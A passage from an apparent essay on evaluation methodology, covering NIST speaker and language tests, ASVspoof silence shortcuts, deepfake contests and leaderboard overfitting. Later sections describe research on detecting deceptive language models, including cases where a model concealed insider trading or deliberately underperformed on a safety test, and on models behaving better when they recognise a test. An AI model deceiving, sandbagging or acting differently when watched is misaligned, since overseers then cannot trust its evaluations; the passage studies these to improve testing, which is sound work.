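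Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. A detector could look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever the model's purpose, but the organiser would still have to establish what the model believes. Written reasoning is clearer evidence, since a written plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such reasoning sound for the models of 2025. However, a model that deceives without writing down its plan would be labelled honest, so a detector that merely spots incriminating words could get a perfect score. An organiser can use these labels to compare how well detectors find deception that models put into words, and should describe the results that way.

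## Testing under conditions that systems have not seen

Early in 2016, a team from Brno University of Technology used features borrowed from speech recognition to get excellent results on noisy, echoing recordings. That autumn, NIST tested speaker recognition on calls in Cantonese and Tagalog, and the same kind of features did badly on these new languages.

An organiser can expose such a weakness by holding out a condition, which means giving teams no data for one kind of test material, such as a language, a telephone network or a method of attack.

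### One difficulty after another

NIST has made its speaker evaluations harder many times, which *Two decades into speaker recognition evaluation* describes as a hallmark of the series. Martin (2012), in *The NIST speaker recognition evaluations*, summarises the first 16 years as mainly English conversations and interviews recorded over telephone lines or room microphones. Later rounds went well beyond these conditions.

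| New difficulty | Introduced | Related research |
|---|---|---|
| Different telephone handsets | 1990s | Correcting scores for the type of handset |
| Mobile phones | Early 2000s | Feature mapping, which adjusts voice measurements for the type of channel |
| Room microphones, then interviews | 2005 to 2008 | Extra models of channel variation, trained on microphone recordings |
| Calls made outside North America, in languages with little training data | 2016 | Adaptation with unlabelled recordings |
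| Sound from online videos | 2018 | Neural networks trained on copies of recordings with added noise and echo |
| Trials that pair a call with a video, or two languages | 2021 | Separate training for each source, and calibration for each kind of trial |
| Several people in one recording | 2024 | Separating the speakers before comparing voices |

NIST's choices probably influenced which methods researchers adopted more than which ones they invented. Matějka and colleagues, who reran old methods and confirmed that the tests had become harder, believe that better techniques emerged in reaction to the new challenges, but the order of events doesn't always fit that account. Eigen-channel compensation was available two years before most researchers noticed it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University got the forerunner of the x-vector to work on short recordings with abundant training data before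 it worked on NIST's standard task. A workshop there also set a challenge on adapting to new recording conditions in 2013, three years before NIST made this central to its own test.

### The 2016 speaker evaluation

For the 2016 test, the Linguistic Data Consortium recruited people outside North America to call their friends and relatives. It encouraged them to use different phones in different places, such as a quiet office or a noisy street, and to talk for ten minutes about anything they liked. The test used calls in Cantonese and Tagalog.

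NIST gave teams a little help with the new setting. It provided labelled recordings of 20 speakers, but these were in Cebuano and Mandarin, which were not in the test. It also provided unlabelled calls, most of them in the test languages, Cantonese and Tagalog, but removed all information about the speaker, sex, language and phone number. Teams could therefore learn what calls in the test languages sounded like, but not which calls came from the same person.

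Sadjadi and colleagues report that performance seemed to drop substantially compared with 2010 and 2012. They attribute the drop mainly to the change of language and telephone network and to the new mix of recording lengths. NIST had changed all of these at once, so the evaluation couldn't separate their effects.

Comparisons within the test were more informative. The best system did much worse when a test recording contained 20 seconds of speech instead of 30, and worse still with 10 seconds. Its calibration also got worse as recordings got shorter. Extra speech beyond 40 seconds made little difference. Errors were much more common in Tagalog than in Cantonese, possibly because the Tagalog calls had passed through an older telephone network. Trials that paired two calls from the same number were easier, as expected, but error rates were still fairly high. Differences between phones therefore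 explained only some of the errors, and changes in a person's voice or surroundings could also have contributed.

The disappointing features came from a neural network trained to tell speech sounds apart. A narrow layer in the middle of the network compresses each moment of speech into a few numbers, called bottleneck features, which a speaker recognition system can use alongside ordinary measurements of the sound. Training such a network requires transcribed speech, which under the fixed condition came from two collections of American telephone calls, Switchboard and Fisher. Matějka and colleagues call the result a bitter surprise and say the most obvious explanation is the difference in languages. They had known about the risk and had worked on training such networks in several languages.

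Other methods used the unlabelled calls to adjust existing systems to the new setting. Zhang, Bahmaninezhad and colleagues (2017) made this a focus of their entry, described in *UTD-CRSS Systems for 2016 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. The Brno team also got better results by comparing each recording with recordings of other people and rescaling its scores accordingly, but only when it chose those people carefully across languages and channels. Large combinations of systems did best, but Kheyrkhah, Tong and colleagues (2017) report that the top single systems achieved 90% of the combinations' performance.

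### How unlabelled recordings help

Adapting a system to a new kind of data is called domain adaptation. The simplest step is to correct a shift that affects every recording. In an invented example, a system represents each voice by a vector of two numbers, which averages (0, 0) over many speakers. Two different speakers have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The system compares voices by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 for these two and would be 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction.

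Suppose a new telephone network adds 5 to both numbers. The strangers are now at (6, 5) and (5, 6), and their cosine is

(6 × 5 + 5 × 6) / (6² + 5²) = 60/61, or about 0.98

The system would mistake nearly everyone on the new network for the same person. But the average of many calls from that network is about (5, 5), and computing it doesn't require knowing who is speaking. Subtracting this average restores the original values.

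It is harder to correct for a change in how much one person's voice varies between calls. A team can group similar unlabelled calls, treat each group as one speaker and measure the variation within the groups. It can then blend this estimate with the old one:

adapted variation = (1 − a) × old variation + a × new variation

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and should be small when the new data is scarce or the groups are unreliable. If one group contains two people, the system will learn to ignore a real difference between their voices.

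### Mixed sources and languages in 2021 and 2024

Starting in 2021, NIST included trials in which the known recording of a speaker was a telephone call and the test recording came from a video, or in which the two recordings were in different languages. Sadjadi and colleagues found that a leading system in the 2021 test did better at every threshold when both recordings came from the same kind of source. It also generally did better when both were in the same language, but the difference was small at the low false alarm rates that mattered most for the official score.

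A newer condition isn't always harder. In the same evaluation, error rates were much lower when both recordings came from videos than when both came from telephone calls. The videos had higher-quality sound, and their speakers and surroundings changed relatively little.

*Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) compared several neural networks on the 2024 test. One design, ReDimNet, had achieved the best published results on VoxCeleb, a benchmark of celebrity interviews. When trained on NIST's telephone speech, it had the worst detection cost of the group's six main networks, 0.784, compared with 0.683 for the best network trained on the same data. Even the smallest of the more conventional networks did better, at 0.747. ReDimNet used less computing power than the others, but larger versions of it had not improved results on the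 development data.

More varied training data made a bigger difference than the choice of design. For the open condition, the group first trained a network on YouTube recordings of 111,284 people, reduced to telephone quality, and then on NIST's calls. This lowered the cost to 0.562, and using longer recordings in the last stage lowered it to 0.491. But a large model pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages brought no such gain, with a cost of 0.681 and a higher equal error rate than the best network trained only on NIST's data.

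The group also found that a system could become too specialised for NIST's test. Before the last stage of training, the network trained only on telephone-quality sound had an equal error rate of 2.42% on VoxCeleb. A version trained on both full-quality and telephone-quality copies had a rate of 1.65%, and its cost on the NIST test was only slightly higher, at 0.582 instead of 0.562. A team that cared only about the official score would choose the first network, but one that had to handle both calls and videos from elsewhere would probably prefer the second.

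Teams had little data to guide such choices, because the development recordings came from only 20 people. On those recordings, a publicly available network scored slightly better than the one trained on both kinds of copy (0.536 against 0.541, where lower is better). On the final test it scored worse (0.611 against 0.582).

In NIST's results, Greenberg and colleagues found large gains from unrestricted training data. They also found that some systems recognised a person better from three 10-second recordings than from three 60-second ones. The 2026 follow-up by Singer and colleagues breaks down the audio results by source, language and other factors, so organisers can see which mismatch caused trouble. They could not tell this from the overall drop in 2016.

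### Language recognition: from known languages to unknown ones

In language recognition, the target languages change from round to round. *NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Martin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) reviews the six rounds from 1996 to 2011. In the accompanying talk, recorded by SuperLectures, NIST describes a move from identification, in which a system picks one language from a list, to detection of one language at a time. The 2003 evaluation was formally a detection task with 12 yes-or-no trials per recording, but evaluators could also use the scores for identification by picking the language with the highest score.

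Martin and Przybocki's *NIST 2003 Language Recognition Evaluation* describes an early test of unknown languages in the 2003 round. NIST added Russian recordings without announcing the language. Systems had more trouble rejecting Russian than rejecting the 12 expected languages, which they had been able to model in advance. The test also included English and Japanese from unfamiliar collections. Four of the six systems correctly identified every 30-second recording from one English collection, but the system that did best on most languages had its greatest difficulty with the other English sources.

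In 2009 NIST made unknown languages a separate, optional test condition. *Language Identification in Short Utterances* reports 23 target languages and 17 others in the data. In the scoring formula, NIST (2009) gave misses a weight of 0.5, false alarms on all the other target languages together 0.3, and false alarms on all the unknown languages together 0.2. With 23 targets, each known alternative had a weight of only 0.3/22, or about 0.014, compared with 0.2 for the unknown languages, so a system that accepted anything unfamiliar would be penalized heavily.

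The same round added telephone-quality speech from Voice of America radio broadcasts. NIST needed many speakers for every language, and paying people to make single calls was becoming expensive. The number of languages had also grown, from 7 in 2005 to 14 in 2007 and 23 in 2009, according to *Multilevel and Session Variability Compensated Language Recognition* (Gonzalez-Dominguez, Lopez-Moreno and colleagues, 2010). Brno researchers had already studied the use of radio speech, and NIST concluded that broadcasts could give comparable results.

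Teams now had to combine speech from calls and broadcasts. Verdet, Matrouf and colleagues compared systems that pooled all the data with systems that modelled the variation in each kind of speech separately and then joined the models. They confirmed that modelling such variation helped greatly, with relative gains of up to 87% over a simpler method.

### Languages that are hard to tell apart

By 2009 the leading systems made so few errors on 30-second recordings that NIST needed more and more data to measure them. Telling Chinese from English was no longer an interesting problem. In 2011 NIST switched to testing systems on pairs of languages. The 24 languages formed 276 pairs, and NIST based each system's overall score on the 24 pairs on which that system performed worst (NIST, 2013). Hundreds of easy pairs could no longer raise a system's average, but two systems' scores might be based on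 different pairs.

Greenberg, Martin and Przybocki (2012), in *The 2011 NIST language recognition evaluation*, report that Hindi and Urdu, and Lao and Thai, were especially difficult pairs to tell apart. The distinction between Hindi and Urdu is largely not linguistic, so some errors may have reflected uncertain labels. There was some progress in separating American from Indian English. Performance on Russian and Ukrainian got worse between 2009 and 2011, and NIST suspected that the training and test recordings came from different sources.

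The 2015 evaluation grouped 20 languages into six clusters of related languages and scored systems on telling the languages within each cluster apart. *Results of The 2015 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Zhao, Banse and colleagues, 2016) reports that the top systems performed similarly overall, but that their results varied widely between clusters. The Slavic cluster was the easiest, while performance on the French cluster was close to random guessing.

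The 2017 round had 14 languages in five clusters and added sound from online videos. The main training set for these languages held 13,956 segments of telephone speech, 2,249 of broadcast speech and no video. Teams also received a development set with 874 video segments. *The 2017 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2018) reports that using the development set well seemed essential for the top systems. It attributes most of the improvement to more complex models and to training on altered copies of the recordings. One team found it useful to weight the data by source and language and to account for a recording's length in calibration (McLaren, Nandwana and colleagues, 2018, *Approaches to multi-domain language recognition*).

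Video was harder on average, but results varied widely by language. *Performance Analysis of the 2017 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2018) found that leading systems did much worse on Caribbean Spanish in the telephone and broadcast recordings than in the videos. For the varieties of Arabic, which source was harder depended on the system. A change of source can affect each language differently, so testing every language in one source and every source in one language would not have revealed these problems.

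In 2022 NIST dropped the clusters and chose languages and varieties spoken in Africa, several of which had little training data. Lee and colleagues report costs from 0.11 to 0.73 in the fixed condition. Systems confused the Arabic of Tunisia, Algeria and Libya, South African English with its Indian-accented variety, and five southern African languages, including Zulu and Xhosa. Oromo and Tigrinya were the easiest to detect, but this may not be because of the languages themselves. They were the only ones from an Ethiopian collection made up entirely of broadcasts, so systems could have used features of the recordings as well.

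### What a repeated core condition is for

New test conditions make results harder to compare with those from earlier years, as happened in 2016. But NIST's speaker test that year showed how badly systems handled Cantonese and Tagalog, which repeating the 2010 test would not have revealed.

An organiser can test new conditions and still compare results with earlier years by keeping part of the test the same. The 2003 language evaluation, for example, used the same 12 languages as in 1996 and recordings from the same collection, including conversations that the Linguistic Data Consortium had not yet released. Two groups took part in both years, and both had improved considerably at all three recording lengths. The Russian recordings and the other additions tested new conditions without affecting this comparison.

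Even so, some of the improvement may have come from new development data rather than better methods. In 2003 the teams could develop their systems on the complete 1996 test, which the earlier entrants had not seen. An organiser could measure how much of the gain came from that data by also rerunning the old systems with it.

Evaluators can still recover part of the core when it has changed. To compare the leading systems of 2015 and 2017, Sadjadi's group left out the videos and applied the 2015 metric to the 2017 results. The later systems generally did better, particularly on the English and Chinese clusters, but did worse on the cluster of Spanish and Portuguese. The comparison is rough because the clusters contained different languages in the two years.

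A core condition still needs fresh recordings for each round. The cheapest solution is to collect enough for several rounds at the start and keep most of them sealed until they are needed. This costs more in the first year, and the core will slowly become unrepresentative as phones and habits change. The organiser should therefore report the core score alongside the scores on new conditions rather than averaging them. If a system's core error rate falls from 4% to 3% but its error rate on a new language is 15%, it has improved on the core condition but is not ready for the new language.

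### Holding out attacks, models and settings

Safety benchmarks often split their examples at random into training and test sets. Suppose an organiser has ten families of attacks on a language model, such as role-play, coded text and instructions hidden in documents, with 100 examples of each. A random split puts every family in both sets, so a filter can score well by recognising variants of attacks in the training set. To measure performance on new kinds of attack, the organiser has to keep whole families out of the training set.

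van Leeuwen and Truong (2007), in *An open-set detection evaluation methodology applied to language and emotion recognition*, offer a way to do this with limited data. For each non-target class, such as a language, developers train the detector without that class and test it on that class, so that knowledge of the class can't inflate the result. With ten attack families, teams would train ten filters, each on nine families, and test each filter on the tenth. But a public list of families lets teams prepare for all of them, so a final test should also contain some that the organiser has never announced.

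The miss rate on the worst held-out family matters more than the average, because attackers can choose their method. Ten families are also a small sample of the attacks people may invent, no matter how many examples each contains.

Organisers can hold out models and settings in the same way. A detector that reads a model's internal activity may depend on details of that model, so the test should include a model from another developer. A monitor trained on chat conversations should also be tested on logs of agents writing code or handling email. Changing one condition at a time shows which change causes a failure, and a few trials that change several at once show whether the problems compound.

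Deception detectors have given mixed results in unfamiliar settings. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One set of training examples came from instructing the model to be honest or deceptive, and another from short role-play scenarios. The researchers then tested the detectors in more realistic situations, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the detector caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

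These detectors transferred well, but the 1% false-alarm rate applies to conversations unrelated to deception. An honest answer about insider trading might set off the detector more often. The researchers did not consider such detectors reliable enough for a robust defence.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested three detection methods on a wider range of lies and found more failures. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. Each method systematically missed some types of lie. The methods had most trouble when a reader could not tell from the conversation alone whether the model was lying. A detector can therefore succeed in several new settings and still fail in the next one, which is a good reason to hold out types of lie as well as scenarios.

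A safety organiser could also copy the 2016 arrangement and give teams unlabelled logs from the new setting, with a few labelled examples from a related one. Companies often have plenty of logs and little time to read them. If only one log in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, a monitor that flags 1% of unlabelled logs has a false alarm rate of almost exactly 1%, so its developers can set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate without labels. They can't estimate the miss rate this way, because the few real cases hardly affect the total number of alerts. To measure the miss rate, the organiser still needs labelled test cases from the new setting.

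## Cues that give the answer away

In NIST's 2021 speaker test, many target trials paired two calls from the same phone number, but no non-target trials did. A system could therefore do better on those target trials by recognising the telephone instead of the voice.

How much a system gains from such a cue depends on which trials contain it. In an invented example, a system's score rises by 2 points on average if the voices match and by another 2 if the handsets match. Each score also includes normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The system is equally good at recognising voices in every row below.

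| Handsets in target trials | Handsets in non-target trials | Average gap in scores | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 4 | 2.3% |
| Different | Different | 2 | 16% |
| Same | Same | 2 | 16% |
| Different | Same | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, the system can get the answer from the handset, so the error rate makes it look far better at recognising voices than it is. In the last row, bank customers like Maria call from borrowed phones while thieves use the customers' own, and the system can't tell customers from thieves. If an organiser's test resembles the first row, collecting more recordings in the same way would not expose the flaw, because they would contain the same cue.

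### Silence in recordings of fake speech

ASVspoof is a series of contests, held since 2015, for systems that detect synthetic, converted or replayed speech. Bonastre and colleagues report equal error rates as low as 0.2% for the best detectors of synthetic and converted speech in 2019.

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the genuine recordings in the 2019 data had longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. Speech synthesisers usually produce no such silence because their developers trim it from the training data. They trained a small neural network on only the length of the opening silence, and it had an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

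Proper detectors seemed to use the same cue. RawNet2, a neural network that the ASVspoof organisers supplied as a baseline in 2021, had an error rate of 3.6% on the 2019 test, but 15.5% after training on recordings with the silence trimmed from both ends. Another network's error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed only the test recordings. This may exaggerate the effect, because the network had not been trained on trimmed recordings. But when they trimmed the training recordings too, the error rate was still 27.3%, compared with 8.3% for the same design with the silence left in.

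The silence had also hidden a weakness against new attacks. The development set used the same six attacks as the training data, but 11 of the 13 attacks in the final test were new, because the organisers wanted to test detectors on unfamiliar fakes. With trimmed recordings, one of Müller's networks had an error rate of only 0.7% on the development set but 26.3% on the final test. With the silence left in, its error rate on the final test was 7.5%, because it could use the silence to detect many of the unfamiliar fakes.

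Silence can also contain legitimate evidence, such as faint background noise that a synthesiser fails to imitate. Trimming removes this evidence too, so the error rate on trimmed recordings may overstate how much a detector relied on the shortcut. The length of the silence is a poor cue because a forger can easily change it.

### How the organisers responded

Müller and colleagues suggested either reissuing the data without the silence or adding examples to balance how long it lasts. A second version of the 2017 data had already corrected inconsistencies in the first, according to *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022).

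In the 2021 contest, the organisers secretly included some recordings from which they had removed everything but speech, and did not count these towards the ranking. According to their full analysis, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the leading systems' error rates for synthetic and converted speech rose from below 10% to above 20% on these recordings. The organisers then removed one kind of silence at a time. The table gives RawNet2's equal error rates in two of the contest's tasks.

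| Silence removed | Speech sent over phone and internet lines | Compressed audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Between words | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| At both ends | 35.0% | 32.3% |
| All | 38.0% | 34.7% |

The last three rows use the same recordings, while the first covers a broader set. Trimming the ends caused nearly all of the drop in performance. Removing the pauses between words helped slightly.

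In the compressed audio task, the best team had an equal error rate of 0.24% on the data for which teams could see their scores during the contest, but 15.6% on the final test. The final test contained genuine recordings from two new collections. The team's error rate was 0.55% when the genuine recordings came only from the 2019 collection and 23.4% when they came from one of the new collections.

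The organisers tried to separate genuine from fake recordings by the proportion of silence alone. With genuine recordings from the 2019 collection, this method had an equal error rate of 10% against all the fakes. With genuine recordings from the new collections, it did little or no better than guessing. The organisers suspect detectors had partly learned the silence pattern of the one collection used for training. But the collections also differed in speakers and recording conditions, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to silence.

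None of this was obvious from the ranking. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) called the results "extremely encouraging" in the first summary of the contest, also titled *ASVspoof 2021*.

The organisers of the next edition removed the silence at both ends of every recording in the final test (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). They also replaced studio recordings of about 100 speakers with recordings that thousands of people made on their own devices. Researchers still use the hidden recordings from 2021 to check that detectors don't depend on silence, for example in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026).

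The 2019 data is also still in use, and the shortcut affects newer methods. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small detector on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a large speech model, to find which layer holds the most useful information. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

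Elabid and Arar also ranked the layers twice, once with the silence left in and once with it trimmed from both the training and test recordings. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.58, so about one pair of layers in five changed order. The best layer stayed the same with mild trimming but changed with stricter trimming. A shortcut can therefore mislead researchers about which method is better, even if they know that it inflates all the scores.

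### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In 2019 and 2020, Facebook (now Meta) ran a contest to detect videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants competed for a million dollars in prizes. The best model on the public leaderboard was right 82.56% of the time. The best on the hidden test, a different model by Selim Seferbekov, was right only 65.18% of the time. This winning model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

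The two percentages may not be comparable, since another page from Meta (2020) gives the 65.18% as average precision instead of accuracy. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* by Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) provides better evidence, as it splits the hidden test by source. Half of the test's 10,000 videos came from the internet. The organisers made the other half the same way as the public videos, but with new people and some new alterations, such as a filter that adds a dog's nose and ears.

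Facebook ranked models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.693. The top five models scored between 0.17 and 0.22 on the videos made for the contest, but between 0.66 and 0.70 on videos from the internet, where one of them did slightly worse than a constant answer of 50%. The models still had some ability to classify the internet videos, with a best area under the ROC curve of 0.734.

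Almost all of the gap came from the change of source. Tuning to the public leaderboard can't explain most of it, because the same models did so well on unseen contest videos. Most of the contest's fakes came from variants of one face-swapping method, and the organisers blended the faces into the videos with a common procedure. Detectors may have learned traces of that process. But the internet videos also differed in cameras, editing and content, and nobody has isolated a single cue comparable to the silence in ASVspoof. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook pointed to the difficulty of detecting fakes made with unfamiliar techniques.

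The rules forbade teams to train on YouTube videos, where a channel's logo might indicate a fake. In the hidden test, the organisers also put the logos of deepfake channels on genuine videos only, so that a model that had learned to associate the logos with fakes would get these videos wrong.

### Checks before release

An organiser can look for shortcuts before any team sees the data. The easiest way is to train very simple classifiers on information that should be irrelevant, such as file size, length, loudness, collection date or the proportion of silence. On 500 genuine and 500 fake recordings, guessing would get 50% right with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a classifier that got 55% right from file size alone would be a warning sign. If the organiser tries 20 cues, one is likely to look significant by chance, but a second set of recordings can confirm which cues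 are real.

The organiser should run this check on the final test as well as the development data. Müller's one-number classifier had an equal error rate of 31% on the 2019 development set, twice its rate on the final test. Training a classifier to tell one source of genuine recordings from another is also worthwhile. The ASVspoof organisers trained one on the proportion of silence, and it separated the 2019 recordings from those in the two newer collections with equal error rates of 12% and 14%.

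Simple classifiers find only the cues that somebody thought to measure, and they can't show whether a more complex system uses those cues. To test that, the organiser can remove one cue at a time and rerun a few baseline systems, as the ASVspoof organisers did with silence. The best test covers all four combinations, with and without the cue in training and in testing. If performance drops when the cue is missing only from the test but recovers after retraining without it, the system relied on the cue but didn't need it. If performance stays low, the rest of the data may not contain enough evidence, or the system may be unable to use it.

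Removing a cue can have side effects. Elabid and Arar warn that strict trimming may cut off quiet speech. They also found that padding short recordings with zeros to a fixed length changed WavLM's measurements of the speech itself. Trimmed recordings are shorter and need more padding, so a careless comparison would confuse the effect of trimming with the effect of padding.

Matched pairs avoid many cues at once, including some that the organiser never noticed. For each genuine recording, the organiser makes a fake with the same speaker, words, background noise and length of silence. A system is then measured by how often it gives the genuine recording the better score. In a speaker test, a target and a non-target trial would use the same handsets, which the organiser could arrange by recruiting people who share a phone. Both recordings in a pair must go through the same processing, because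 if only the fakes are compressed and saved a second time, the extra compression becomes a new cue.

A second hidden test can't replace these checks if it comes from the same source as the first. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports no major changes in rank when the leading entries were run on a further private set. This is good evidence that nobody had tuned their entry to the first test set, but the ranking would have been just as stable if both sets contained the same shortcut.

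### When the cue reveals that it is a test

A cue in a test can reveal to an AI model that somebody is testing it rather than using it. The model's recognition of this is called evaluation awareness. The model might then behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, its rate in real use is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%, nearly three times as high. A second model that misbehaves 2.8% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score.

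One of the three main ways researchers measure evaluation awareness is to read what the model writes while it works. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier findings. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, describes such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training.

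These percentages depend on what the researchers count. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and mentions of a sandbox, so a stricter standard would give lower figures. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues note this limitation, citing Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Training a model to stop mentioning tests therefore would not show that it had stopped recognising them.

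The second method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. The best area under the ROC curve was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 models on a newer set of 746 transcripts and found areas from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones. The two studies' figures can't be compared directly because the transcripts and questions were different.

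This method also lets a judge use the assistant's writing style as a shortcut. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations, with each of the six as the assistant in some of them. The assistant's identity should not have mattered, because none of the conversations were tests. But the judges answered "test" for 41% of those with Claude Opus, 53% of those with GPT models and 60% of those with Gemini models. The assistant's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the answers, mostly because of its writing style. If a researcher takes the tests from one company's model and the real conversations from another's, a judge can partly tell them apart by style.

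An OpenAI group had proposed making realistic material by deleting the last reply in a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the effect of the original assistant remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using real conversations with models from the same family as the judge. The choice of question also matters, because the questions that worked best for one model could make another look less aware than it was, by up to 0.08 in the area under the curve.

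The third method looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. Researchers have used simple classifiers to find such signs in several openly available models. The method doesn't rely on the model's honesty, but outsiders can't use it on models whose developers keep the internals private.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that strengthen or suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several from 2025, and one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which these changes affected how models behaved in safety tests. So a low rate of misbehaviour in a test can depend partly on the model believing it is being tested. But changing an internal signal may, like trimming silence, alter more than the intended cue. For example, it could make the model less cautious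 in general. Researchers can check for this by making changes of the same size in unrelated directions and comparing the results.

The transcript studies are weaker evidence about behaviour. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, and Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if models answer honestly. Comparing the tests in which a model mentions being evaluated with those in which it doesn't is not enough to show that suspicion changes behaviour, because the most artificial scenarios may also contain the most obvious temptations, which a model might resist whether or not it suspected a test.

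The checks for shortcuts can help here too. An organiser can train a simple classifier to separate test scenarios from real logs by message length or wording, then rewrite the scenarios until the classifier fails. To make matched pairs, the organiser can take a real log, add an opportunity to misbehave with as few changes as possible, then copy the edited log and add an obvious sign of a test, such as a made-up company name. If the model behaves better in the second copy, the sign has affected it. If it behaves the same in both, it may have ignored the sign or recognised both copies as tests. The organiser therefore also needs to ask the model whether each copy is a test, in a separate run so that the question doesn't influence its behaviour.

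## How often teams may see their scores

In NIST's 2024 speaker evaluation, teams learned nothing about their scores until after the deadline. Many other contests have a live leaderboard, where a team can see its score within minutes or days, change its system and submit again. Teams find out quickly what works, which speeds up research. But a team can also use what each score reveals about the hidden answers to fit its system to that particular test.

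### The best of 27 equally good systems

Suppose 27 systems each have a true accuracy of 90%, and an organiser tests them on 1,000 items. As in the earlier example with 20 systems, chance spreads their measured accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points if they err independently. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so

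expected overstatement = 2.0 × 0.95, or about 1.9 points

The winner would appear to be 91.9% accurate, but on new items of the same kind it would average 90%.

This effect grows slowly with the number of systems. With 1,000 equally good systems, the best would score about 3 points too high. A larger test shrinks the effect, and with 10,000 items the best of 27 systems would score 0.6 points too high.

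A team can inflate its score much more by using earlier scores to build the next entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. A team that knows nothing about the task repeatedly submits random yes-or-no answers to 4,000 questions. It keeps the submissions that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each one matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 400 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 57%, while the best single submission would score about 52%. Both would average 50% on new questions.

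### Limiting what each score reveals

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how many questions researchers can answer accurately with one test set when each question may depend on the earlier answers. The number can grow exponentially with the size of the test set if researchers fix all their questions in advance, but only in proportion to the size if they adapt their questions and the organiser reports exact averages. Adding a little random noise to each answer raises the limit to roughly the square of the size.

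The noise hides the influence of any single test item, so a team can't fit its system to the quirks of individual items. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a "reusable holdout" of this kind, which researchers can consult only through an algorithm that limits overfitting. The guarantees against overfitting are very conservative because they have to hold for the most damaging possible series of questions. At the accuracy a contest needs, they may cover few submissions to a test of ordinary size.

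Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's best score is 90%. If its next system scores 90.6%, the leaderboard still shows 90%, just as it would if the system had scored 85%. The team therefore learns almost nothing from small, lucky gains. With k submissions and n test items, and leaving out constant factors, the error on the leaderboard is

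ordinary leaderboard, under the random-guess attack: at least √(k / n)

Ladder, whatever the team does: at most (log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so thousands of extra submissions hardly raise it. But teams can't see small improvements, even real ones. If each change to a system adds 0.3 points, the team's leaderboard score won't change until it has combined four of them. The Ladder also needs a reasonably large test set, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that it could overfit severely on a small one.

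Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin on 1,785 submissions to a photo contest run by Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests. During a contest, Kaggle shows scores on one part of the hidden data (the public leaderboard) and bases the final ranking on the rest (the private leaderboard). The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's method, largely because there was little overfitting to prevent.

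### Reused tests have held up better than feared

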